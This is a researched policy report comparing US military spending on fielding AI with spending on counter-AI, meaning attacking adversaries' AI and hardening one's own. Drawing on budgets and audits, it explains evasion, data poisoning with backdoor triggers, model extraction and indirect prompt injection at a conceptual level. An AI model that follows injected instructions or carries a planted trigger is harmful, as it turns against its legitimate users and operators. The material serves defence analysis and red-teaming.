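# Counter-AI and military AI: how efforts to defeat and protect AI compare with spending on fielding it

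## What is counter-AI, and how can its maturity be compared with that of military AI?

An image classifier is a program that has learned from labelled pictures to sort new ones into categories. Armed forces use classifiers to search drone and satellite footage for tanks, artillery and radars, because cameras record far more than analysts can watch. The program marks a shape as a probable gun, an analyst checks the mark, and a commander decides whether to fire. The enemy tries to keep real guns unmarked and get dummies fired on, while the classifier's owner wants the marks to stay correct.

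China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has practised deceiving AI-assisted targeting. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which a Blue Force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as the Red Force's artillery. Red had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with false signatures that imitated the traces troops and equipment leave on sensors. Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them, and had lost more than half of its firing units by the time staff stopped the exercise. However, decoys misled gunners long before software helped to aim the guns, and Defense One did not separate what fooled the AI from what fooled the people.

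Counter-AI includes offensive measures to defeat an adversary's AI and defensive measures to protect one's own AI from deliberate attack. The defensive half is also called hardening, which means making an AI system keep working when someone is trying to make it fail. Hardening is narrower than general reliability. For example, a classifier that misses tanks in fog has a reliability problem, but it needs hardening if it misses them because an enemy has painted a pattern on the turrets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, makes the same distinction. It excludes flaws, such as plain inaccuracy, that arise without an attacker.

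Both halves draw on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, and often use the same tools. A program that generates pictures to fool a classifier can be used to attack an enemy's model or to test one's own. Chinese companies sell such programs as defensive products, but Defense One pointed out that they also sharpen the skills needed for attack. This report therefore classifies activities by their purpose. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation counts red teams, groups that play the enemy and attack a system to find its weaknesses, as an offensive capability. This report counts a red team's work as defensive when it attacks its own side's classifier so that the flaws can be repaired.

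### An unsettled word

Officials and analysts disagree on what "counter-AI" means. Bastian (2022) of the Army Cyber Institute used it for defences and for assessments of how far a system degrades under attack, in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a webinar for CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre on cybersecurity. He called the enemy's measures "adversarial AI". Chinese military (PLA) writers tend to use "counter-AI warfare" for targeting the opponent's AI, although Chinese commanders also drill their own staff to notice when their machines are wrong.

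Other uses of the term have little to do with attacks on AI. Vergun's *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official* reports a prediction by the head of the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center that a battle between AI and counter-AI would leave people asking what was true, which is closer to a worry about deception in general. CSIAC's *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques* deals with AI that protects against cyberattacks. Congress added another sense in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, for fiscal year 2026, which ordered a new steering committee to develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" against adversaries' use of advanced AI. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), refers to a legal definition of artificial intelligence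 but does not define the counter-strategies. Searching official documents for the term will therefore turn up unrelated work and miss relevant work that goes by another name.

The outer limit of counter-AI is harder to define. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study that the Atlantic Council ran with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, lists the ways an adversary could attack military AI. Spies could steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. An adversary could also poison the model's training data, blind or spoof the sensors that feed it, cut the data links, or physically wreck data centres, cables and satellites. The PLA's scheme is about as broad. It targets data, algorithms and computing power, and its means include missile strikes. Under definitions this broad, a bomber counts as counter-AI whenever its target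 is a data centre, and so a large part of any armed force qualifies.

Bastian's briefing contains a more useful test. He observed that AI countermeasures share the goals of traditional ones, such as escaping detection, but that engineers design them specifically to defeat AI. By that test, a coating that imitates another vehicle's radar and heat profile to mislead a classifier is counter-AI, while a jammer that cuts any radio link is electronic warfare, even if the link feeds a model. This narrow definition makes the counter-AI effort look smaller because it leaves out weapons that would in practice degrade an enemy's AI. It is still better for a comparison, because a broad definition would count nearly everything.

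### Four kinds of attack

The attacks that matter most here are evasion, poisoning, extraction and prompt injection. The descriptions follow the NIST taxonomy, with one simplification under extraction.

**Evasion** alters the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The Cipher Brief's article describes a hypothetical case in which a pattern on a vehicle causes a drone's vision system to classify the vehicle as civilian infrastructure, without any hacking.

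**Poisoning** happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds corrupted examples to the data or tampers with the training process. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a small white square, appears in the image.

**Extraction** means stealing the model or its data, often by sending the model many queries and studying the answers. Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" only for attacks that steal details of the model itself, and have separate names for attacks that recover training data. Here, "extraction" covers both.

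**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, the systems that read and write text. An application combines its designer's instructions with text from a less trusted source, and the attacker hides his own instructions in that text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, without interacting with the application himself, and the victim is usually the model's legitimate user. The weakness is basic to the technology because generative AI cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one, as GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) explains.

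An attacker's options depend heavily on what he knows about the system. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of it, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, he has little or none, though he may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. In Bastian's military examples, an enemy might recover a model's details by breaking into the code base, or capture a device with the model locked inside and probe it. Bastian added a "hidden box" case, in which the enemy has no access and can only guess from the other side's habits what kind of AI it uses.

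Even then an attack is possible in principle. The attacker trains a stand-in model, designs inputs that fool it, and presents them to the real system in the hope that they work there too. Keeping details of the target classifier secret makes this harder but does not rule it out, and how often it works has to be tested by experiment.

### How American defence money is recorded

The United States publishes more about its military spending than most countries do, so the comparison relies heavily on American records. These records classify money by its legal purpose, so they are little help in tracking spending on any one technology. Congress funds the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) through separate accounts. The most relevant are research, development, test and evaluation; procurement, which buys finished equipment;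 and operation and maintenance, which pays for running things, from fuel to software subscriptions. The defence bills use the same divisions. Research, for example, has its own title in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

The research account is divided into numbered lines called program elements, which the Pentagon breaks down into projects with short written descriptions. One element may hold a single weapon or dozens of loosely related studies. Since fiscal year 2021, Congress has let some software programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single research line, so the accounts no longer fully separate these kinds of spending.

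The classifier shows why "AI" is not a standard category in this system. Research money may pay for the algorithm, procurement money for the drone that carries the camera, and the operating account for the cloud computing and the analysts' training. None of those budget lines has to have "AI" in its title, and most will also pay for other things.

Spending on counter-AI is even harder to find. If a contractor spends an extra month training a classifier on deceptive pictures, that cost is included in the price of the classifier. Deceptive coatings may be funded through a camouflage programme, and offensive work may be secret. The 2026 defence act has a subtitle on artificial intelligence under its title on cyberspace matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but that subtitle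 is a heading for policy provisions, not a budget account.

What a dollar figure means also depends on its stage in the budget process. The president sends Congress a request, the NDAA authorizes programmes and recommends amounts, and a separate appropriations law supplies the money. Only the amount in the appropriations law is an enacted sum. For example, the $1.15 trillion for national defence that the Senate Armed Services Committee said its 2027 bill supported was a proposal and gave the Pentagon no money to spend. Congress may cut, increase or ignore a request, and the Pentagon can later move some money between budget lines. A request for fielding AI, meaning getting it to operational users, should therefore not be compared directly with an enacted sum for protecting it.

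### Who checks, and a scale for comparison

Money measures effort, and effort can mislead in both directions. Some useful protection is nearly free. Bastian demonstrated the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source software library that then had 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, and a unit can run it without any budget line. A large programme, on the other hand, may deliver nothing that soldiers use. Evidence about results comes mainly from three bodies:

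- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress and recommends corrections, which agencies may accept or refuse.
- The Pentagon's inspector general is an auditor inside the department but independent of its chain of command, and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary.
- The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of weapons and reports to Congress on whether they work in the hands of ordinary troops and whether they are survivable, meaning still able to do their mission under attack, including cyber and electronic attack.

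They often examine the work of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. Harrigan (2026), a North Carolina congressman, has proposed an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that describes the office chief's job as coordinating the Pentagon's efforts to develop AI, mature it and move it into operational use.

Comparing military AI with counter-AI requires a scale that fits both. The Pentagon grades technology on a nine-level readiness scale devised by NASA, but that scale describes a device's technical state, not whether anyone has asked for it or set aside money for it. This reference therefore uses its own five-step scale, given below, which has no official standing.

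| Step | What has to exist | Example: protecting a target classifier from deceptive paint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research result | A method that works under laboratory conditions | A way of training that reduces errors on doctored test pictures |
| 2. Prototype | Working software or equipment that people outside the laboratory have tried | A hardened classifier that analysts try out on real drone footage |
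| 3. Stated requirement | A law, order or requirements document in which someone with authority demands the capability | A document that obliges the supplier to show resistance to deceptive paint |
| 4. Funded program of record | An approved requirement with its own planned funding over several years | A budget line that pays for attack tests and retraining each year |
| 5. Routine use with training and testing | Operational units that use the capability and train with it, and testers who check it against a realistic enemy | Analysts who rehearse against painted vehicles, and testers who repeat the attack after each software update |

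Systems do not always reach the steps in order. A command can buy a commercial AI product and use it daily without a program of record, but the product falls short of step five until its users train with it and someone tests it properly. Step four is also becoming harder to recognize. *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the 2026 defence act moves the Pentagon towards managing acquisitions in portfolios. The sign of step four is therefore an approved need with several years of funding, whatever its label.

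Not every AI system needs a matching defence. Bastian cautioned that some raise no strong counter-AI concerns, and a tool that formats travel claims offers an enemy much less than one that identifies artillery. The comparison is fairest for systems that an enemy has reason and opportunity to attack. Secrecy also limits the comparison, especially for offensive counter-AI, because governments have good reason to hide what they can do to an opponent's AI. A low position on the scale therefore means only that public evidence does not support a higher one.

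## How much is spent on military AI, and how widely is it used?

For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for artificial intelligence and the command networks that use it. It asked for another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated drones in the air, on land and at sea. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists both sums. Each is about 4 percent of the $1.45 trillion defence request.

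Most of this money depends on a law that Congress had not passed when the Pentagon sent its request. The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion in regular appropriations and $350 billion in "mandatory" money, which it hoped to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Congress had used reconciliation in 2025, and the Pentagon planned to use $151.5 billion of the proceeds in fiscal 2026. For 2027 it assumed that Congress would pass another such bill. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the priorities for which the department sought mandatory funds. By July 2026, however, leading Republican appropriators had cast doubt on the plan, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), an article on the defence website War on the Rocks.

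The table separates the two kinds of money in the 2027 request. The last column is the total minus the reconciliation money.

| Purpose | Total ($ billion) | Reconciliation | Regular appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | at least 46.0 | at most 12.5 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 39.2 | 14.8 |
| Defences against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 | 6.2 |

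The AI row gives limits instead of exact figures because the comptroller's documents cannot be fully reconciled. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists two further AI lines: $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret, and $500 million for projects under the department's new AI strategy. It is unclear whether the $58.5 billion includes them. If it does, the regular AI request falls to $9.6 billion.

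### What the AI money would buy

The $46.0 billion is for computing infrastructure. The Pentagon wants government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres, regional computing centres beside its combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run operations), and containerized computers for troops in the field. Its organizations now buy clusters of AI chips separately, which the Pentagon calls inefficient and financially unsustainable. It also describes the $46.0 billion as a multi-year investment, so the figure overstates the annual cost of military AI.

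The rest is closer to what most people would call fielding AI. The Pentagon requested $6.8 billion to build AI into weapons, sensors and office work, and $2.2 billion for AI research. It also requested $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. These requests and the infrastructure total $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion of the headline figure unexplained.

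The sum to compare with counter-AI spending is therefore much smaller than $58.5 billion. Integration and the two command systems come to $9.1 billion. Even that includes some ordinary networking, because the heading also covers the Pentagon's long-running effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services.

### What the drone money would buy

The $54.0 billion for autonomy is easy to confuse with the $53.6 billion reconciliation request for Drone Dominance, an initiative of the secretary of war. The $54.0 billion covers drones and other uncrewed systems from both kinds of funding but excludes defences against enemy drones, whereas $14.4 billion of the Drone Dominance request is for shooting down or disabling them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion of other spending to Drone Dominance, for a total of more than $74 billion.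 Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that this would be the Pentagon's largest investment in drones and counter-drone weapons so far.

Little of the Drone Dominance money is identifiably for AI. The largest part, $16.9 billion, buys drones. Another $13.5 billion pays for a supply network, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms, and $4.3 billion goes to people, exercises and upkeep. The part closest to AI is $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and control layers that let many machines work together. A remotely piloted drone may contain no learned model, so adding the whole autonomy budget to the AI budget would greatly overstate the military AI spending against which counter-AI is compared.

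The budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new organization for drones and autonomy, is nearly $55 billion, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, which cited Breaking Defense. ExecutiveGov also reported that the group would replace Replicator, an earlier drive to field drones quickly. Much of the group's budget must overlap with Drone Dominance, because the two would otherwise total about $108 billion, far above the $74 billion that officials gave for all drone and counter-drone technology.

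### Growth since earlier years

ExecutiveGov reported that the $74 billion request for drones would triple the fiscal 2026 level, which implies that level was about $25 billion.

The growth in AI spending is harder to measure. The comptroller's overview compares the 2027 request for space with the amount enacted for 2026, but makes no such comparison for AI. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the Pentagon requested $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy for fiscal 2021. The increase since then is clearly very large, but the 2027 AI figure also includes command networks and several years of data-centre construction, so dividing it by the 2021 figure would exaggerate the growth.

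Enacted sums are available for science and technology as a whole, which covers research in every field up to early demonstrations. The Pentagon spent $18.7 billion on it in 2025 and received $27.8 billion for 2026, including reconciliation money. It requested $25.7 billion for 2027, a cut of 8 percent. It attributed the cut partly to the extra money that had let it start work early in 2026, and partly to moving $1.5 billion away from research it considered weak or insufficiently military. The surge in AI money is therefore mainly for computing power and use, not for early research in general.

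### Why no two totals agree

Konaev and colleagues showed how much an estimate depends on the method of counting. They looked only at science and technology in the fiscal 2020 budget books of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. These books divide program elements and projects into smaller pieces of work, which the researchers called components. They searched the descriptions for two lists of keywords. The AI list included "neural network" and "computer vision", while the autonomy list included "unmanned" and "swarm", as well as general words like "algorithm" and "predictive". Of 2,312 components, 287 matched the AI list and 789 matched the autonomy list.

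Counting the full cost of every program element that mentions AI includes a lot of unrelated work. For example, the Air Force's University Research Initiatives, with a planned cost of $1.15 billion over seven years, counted as AI because its description named AI among many research topics, although none of its six components contained an AI keyword. Counting only components avoids this problem but misses projects whose costs the services did not break down that far. The researchers therefore calculated a component total, a program-element total, and a maximum that added matching projects and components from elsewhere in the budget.

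For fiscal years 2018 to 2020, the estimates total $5.9 billion to $11.6 billion for AI and $14.3 billion to $23.4 billion for autonomy. They partly count the same research, because 198 of the 287 AI components also counted as autonomy. Even the lowest AI estimate averages about $2 billion a year, more than twice the $800 million the Pentagon labeled as AI in its 2021 request. The study also left out later development, procurement and operating money, so it would miss a subscription to a commercial AI service. But program managers had a reason to mention AI in descriptions of work that barely used it. Konaev and colleagues advised treating their figures more as a sign of priorities than as a measure of funding.

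The Pentagon does not have a complete picture either. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) examined the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, which is supposed to oversee technology development across the services. An official there estimated that the office's data collection captured about 70 to 80 percent of the services' ongoing technology projects. The Washington Times (2026) applied this estimate to a few key fields, including AI, that had each received more than $1 billion in 2025, but GAO reported it for technology projects in general. The estimate also comes from one official and counts projects, not dollars, so it can't be used to correct a total for AI spending.

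GAO heard conflicting explanations. Officials in the research office said that the services were slow to answer requests and did not seem to know about all of their own work. Air Force officials said that the office received more data than it had the staff to analyse. Combatant commands also pay for some research that the services and the research office may not know about. The office has begun a trial that extracts spending by technology directly from budget submissions, but it has not decided how to classify work that belongs to several fields. Konaev and colleagues had the same difficulty with AI and autonomy.

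Because of these problems, a total for military AI can be wrong by a factor of two even if the arithmetic is correct, so only a large difference between military AI and counter-AI would mean much.

### The strategy of January 2026

The policy behind the 2027 request dates from 9 January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader.

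| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for battle management from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations with AI, to stay ahead of opponents who use it |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years |
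| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which the public text hardly explains |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents quickly and securely for office work |

Users had to demonstrate each project within six months, by early July 2026, and project leaders had to report progress every month. Each service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same pattern. Officials who refused a data request from the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, had to justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange for suppliers to deliver new AI models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them.

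Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which in AI research usually means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. In that sense, the sentence is not about enemy attack. Another passage, more relevant to protecting AI, lists test and evaluation, certification and authorizations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it may run on military networks) among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. Hegseth also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

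The strategy contains few instructions on security. Hegseth called for technical standards for new secure data centres, wanted secure methods for deploying agents, and allowed the CDAO to release data only in line with security guidelines. These measures protect computers and information, and could make it harder to steal a model or poison its training data. The public text has no instruction to harden models against deliberate deception or to have red teams attack them before use. Swarm Forge is the closest it comes to offensive counter-AI, since that project includes fighting against AI-enabled capabilities, but the phrase could equally mean shooting down autonomous drones. The strategy has a classified annex, which may contain more on protecting and defeating AI.

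Hegseth ordered the CDAO to track three publicly stated measures of success: deployment speed, how much people use each system, and its effect on missions. Further funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. A programme that spends two months testing its model against doctored images would score worse on speed, and would gain nothing on the other two measures unless the testing improved its results in the field.

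### Does the strategy have the money?

Lackey argued in July 2026 that the administration's AI plans exceeded their funding. He works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to combatant commands, and he declared the company's commercial interest. His article is about two White House directives of June 2026, an executive order and a national security memorandum on adopting AI, and not about Hegseth's strategy, but the question of whether funding matches the plans applies to that strategy too.

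He first points out that most commands buy AI tools from the operation and maintenance account, which also pays for training, flying hours and repairs. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, heavily strained that account. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller put the war's cost at $29 billion, and the Navy was already cutting exercises and flying hours. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, but included no line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

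The argument is partly right for the January strategy. Hegseth planned to fund its projects in fiscal 2026 from the services' existing AI budgets, the reconciliation money Congress provided in 2025, and a reserve that the Pentagon allocates during the year, although he gave no total. For 2027, the reconciliation request contains the $500 million set aside for the projects, the $46.0 billion for data centres and most of the drone money. If the reconciliation bill fails, the infrastructure that the strategy relies on loses most of its planned funding.

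Adoption would still continue, because the $6.8 billion for building AI into military systems and the $2.3 billion for the two command systems are listed outside the reconciliation total, and the Pentagon can also find money at short notice. In August 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to provide up to $243.9 million for services from the software company Palantir through March 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). He did not identify the budget lines that would pay for it. Lackey makes a good case that the operating account was under pressure in 2026, but the wider evidence does not show a general shortage of money for military AI.

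### Two systems in use

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI effort. Palantir supplies the software, which brings together large amounts of military data for commanders and their staffs. Vincent describes it as increasingly central to the Pentagon's plans for command and control. In its 2027 budget materials, the Pentagon requests more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the system, as part of an initiative to equip joint headquarters with AI. That is nearly twice what it requested for all AI in 2021. The request does not show the value of Palantir's contracts or how many people use the system. The $243.9 million in Feinberg's memo should not be added to it, because he linked that money to delays in making and maintaining munitions and did not name the products.

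The Joint Fires Network, which shares the $2.3 billion budget item with Maven, has been slow to move into the regular budget despite wide demand. The network gives commanders from different services a common picture of targets so they can plan strikes together. The research office built the prototype with the US Indo-Pacific Command because it was unclear which service should lead the work, and its officials told GAO that the services had not invested enough. By early 2026 the network was becoming an Air Force program of record, a move from step two to step four on this report's five-step scale.

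GenAI.mil is a platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models, and the Pentagon is adding models from the leading American companies in phases. Hegseth wants it to reach all three million military and civilian personnel, at every level of classification. A reported total of 1.5 million users would be half of that workforce. Neither his strategy nor the budget overview's account of the platform includes a user count that would confirm the figure. If the figure counts everyone who has ever signed in, it does not show how many people use the platform daily.

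An enemy could also attack the two systems in different ways. Maven's users work on operations, so false data could affect a targeting decision. GenAI.mil is mostly an office tool, but its language models process documents from many sources, which exposes them to prompt injection. Budget requests and user totals don't show whether staff have trained for such attacks or whether testers have tried them.

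## How much is spent on defeating AI and protecting it from attack?

The best-known figure comes from Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET and a former director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He said at the Intelligence and National Security Summit on 4 September 2019 that less than one percent of funding for AI research and development was going to AI security, according to C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019).

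Matheny's figure referred to AI research in general, at a time when both the Pentagon and private companies were putting more money into it. It was therefore not a share of any defence budget, and it left out what armed forces spend on buying and running AI. C4ISRNET paraphrased his remark and gave no source or method for the figure. The attacks he meant were adversarial examples (a form of evasion), trojans (a form of poisoning) and model inversion (a form of extraction).

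Matheny argued for spending more because of the cost of adding security later. Engineers were still adding protection to computer systems whose designers had left it out in the 1980s or earlier, and he expected similar repairs to AI to cost billions of dollars unless developers built in security from the start.

### How the estimate spread

Matheny's colleague Ben Buchanan soon passed the figure on to Congress. In *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*, an article based on his testimony to a House subcommittee, Buchanan wrote that Matheny "estimates that only around 1%" of AI research spending goes to security, and called this far too low. The earlier wording was "less than" rather than "around", but the difference matters little for such a rough number. Buchanan's wording confirms that the figure was Matheny's own estimate, and he cited no data set or study.

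The claim reached its largest audience in March 2021, through the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had created in 2018. The commission wrote that protecting AI had been "an afterthought in engineering and fielding AI systems" and that too little had been invested in research. A footnote to that sentence in the commission's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* adds the estimate of less than 1 percent. The footnote cites only the C4ISRNET article, in a copy on CSET's website.

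The commission's footnote cites a news report of a remark by Matheny, one of its own members, but does not name him, so a reader could easily mistake it for independent support. Matheny had run a research agency and was well placed to judge, so he may have been right, but the commission's use of the figure does not make it more reliable.

The commission had better evidence that few organizations were ready for attacks, citing a survey in which only three of 28 said they had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. That result concerns tools and comes from a study of industry, so it cannot be converted into a share of military spending.

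Siva Kumar and Anderson, one of whom co-wrote that survey, are security specialists who later wrote *AI Security*, an article with an excerpt from their 2023 book. It reports that very few government or commercial bodies had invested in securing AI, even as many adopted it, and it credits the commission with persuading Congress to give the Pentagon's AI testers more money. The only sum it gives, $740.5 million for 2021, can't be used to measure spending on securing AI, because it is a misprint of $740.5 billion, the size of that year's entire defence authorization.

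### Has anyone measured the share since?

Researchers have since counted papers, which is easier than tracing money. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a CSET map that groups scientific papers by how they cite each other. They searched for groups in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 percent contained words associated with safety research. They found 42 and, after reading samples of titles and abstracts, kept eight, with 15,197 papers in total.

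The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of the study, put the total number of AI papers at more than 1.9 million, so safety research made up about 0.8 percent. Safety is broader than security, and five of the eight groups were about understanding how models work or teaching them what people want. The other three, on robustness, had 6,154 papers, or about 0.3 percent of all AI papers. Most were about adversarial examples, though some dealt with failures that no attacker had caused. The method also missed relevant papers in other groups, so 0.3 percent is probably too low.

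In March 2022, CSET (2022) told the White House science office that, by some estimates, less than 1 percent of AI research was about security. Its footnote cited Toner and Acharya's count of papers on safety instead of Matheny, who had made a similarly worded claim about funding for security. Shares of papers and funding can differ widely, because a company may spend billions of dollars on a model and publish little about it.

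Toner and Acharya found almost no robustness papers in their groups before 2014 and rapid growth from about 2017. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a later analysis by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, found a larger share for safety research as a whole. It identified about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output of these articles more than quadrupled over the period. The analysis used a machine-learning model to find the articles and a deliberately broad definition that covered safety, security and related concerns. The larger share partly reflects that definition, so it does not show that Matheny was wrong about security.

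More recently, the Paris Peace Forum (2026), which had consulted researchers and funders, estimated that philanthropies spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI, or 0.25 percent. The estimate excludes work funded by governments and AI companies, including all the military programmes discussed below.

None of these paper counts measures the share of AI research money that goes to security, but they suggest that Matheny's figure was about right for research attention in 2019. It is best understood as an informed estimate from that year, not as a current figure or a share of military spending.

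### Counter-AI money in the defence budget

Each year the Pentagon sends Congress a list of its research programmes with the president's budget, most recently the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The list gives totals for program elements, and most counter-AI work is too small to have its own element. These smaller efforts are described, if at all, in the longer justification books.

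The clearest case is GARD, DARPA's programme for defending AI against deception. DefenseScoop (2024) found in the Pentagon's budget justification books that it requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

DARPA later began SABER, which attacks the Pentagon's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. Its programme manager was Bastian, whose 2022 webinar on AI countermeasures supplied the definition of counter-AI used here. According to DARPA, he said that no well-developed capability existed for checking AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities. On 1 February 2026 the agency awarded a SABER contract to the defence company BAE Systems (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). SABER is therefore receiving money, but its annual budget is not established.

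The table lists the main counter-AI efforts with a claim to public money in fiscal 2024 to 2027. "Not established" means that the separate sum or budget line is unclear, not that spending is zero.

| Work | Program element | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD (DARPA) | Not established | 10.0 requested | 0 requested | Ended | Ended |
| SABER (DARPA) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Contract awarded, sum not established | Not established |
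| Army cyber research alliance | Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance, project CB5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 requested | Not established |
| Army research alliances (borderline) | University and Industry Research Centers, project AB7 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 29.7 requested | Not established |
| Other adversarial machine learning in the services' laboratories | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
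| AI assurance and red-teaming (CDAO) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| AI testing (Test Resource Management Center) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The known total falls after 2024, but this does not prove that the Pentagon cut counter-AI research. The total includes a published figure for GARD but none for SABER, so it would fall even if DARPA had spent more on SABER than on GARD.

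Small programmes are easy to miss in DARPA's budget. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*, a page on a website that tracks federal budgets, describes budget element 0603469E, which covers electronics, quantum science, materials, communications, AI and cyber technology. The Pentagon requested $345.6 million for the element in fiscal 2026. A programme the size of GARD would be about 3 percent of that.

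Following an element from year to year can also mislead. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists a 2026 request of zero for another DARPA element, number 0602303E. A zero may mean that the work has ended or that the agency has moved it to a different element, so it isn't enough to show a cut.

The same difficulty arises at the CDAO. Its appropriations rose from $10.3 million in fiscal 2022 to $320.4 million in 2023, when it was taking over from an earlier AI centre, and fell in 2025, according to Forecast International's *Budget Trends and the Future of AI in U.S. Defense*. These totals cover the whole office, which mostly works on getting AI into use. In November 2022 the office asked companies for AI testing tools, including some to measure resistance to attack, as Siva Kumar and Anderson reported, but the request does not show how much it spent on testing that resistance.

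Spending on testing in general is easier to find. The account for operational testing was $336.7 million in 2024 and $348.7 million in 2025, and the Department of Defense requested $416.1 million for 2026. The account covers military systems of every kind, including ships and missiles that contain no learned model. Some of it may pay for attacks on AI, but counting all of it would greatly overstate counter-AI spending. The same problem applies to the budget of the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges and facilities, because a range can serve many kinds of test.

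### The Army's research alliances

The Army's cyber research alliance, a partnership of its laboratories with companies and universities, studies how to protect Army networks and has a budget line of about $5.5 million a year. In fiscal 2026 the Army planned to spend all of it on one project, which Forecast International describes in *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning*.

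Part of that project is hardening network intrusion detectors. These programs increasingly rely on machine learning, so an attacker may try to manipulate them as well as break into the network. The researchers plan to study such manipulation. They also want detectors that cope with new attacks without constant retraining, which takes a detector out of use and can make it worse at recognizing some threats while it improves on others.

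The rest is ordinary network defence that uses AI. For example, the researchers plan to train classifiers in simulated networks so that they need only a few labelled examples from the real network. This would be useful even if no enemy tried to fool the classifiers. The project also covers cyber deception, or tricks that mislead intruders. This would be offensive counter-AI if the intruder were using AI and the trick were designed to fool that AI, but the project description does not mention this.

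The cyber alliance is therefore only partly counter-AI, and the budget does not show how large that part is. The larger budget line, for the Army's collaborative research and technology alliances, is even less specific to counter-AI because it is not limited to cybersecurity. It would add mostly unrelated research to the total, but excluding it could miss some spending on protecting AI.

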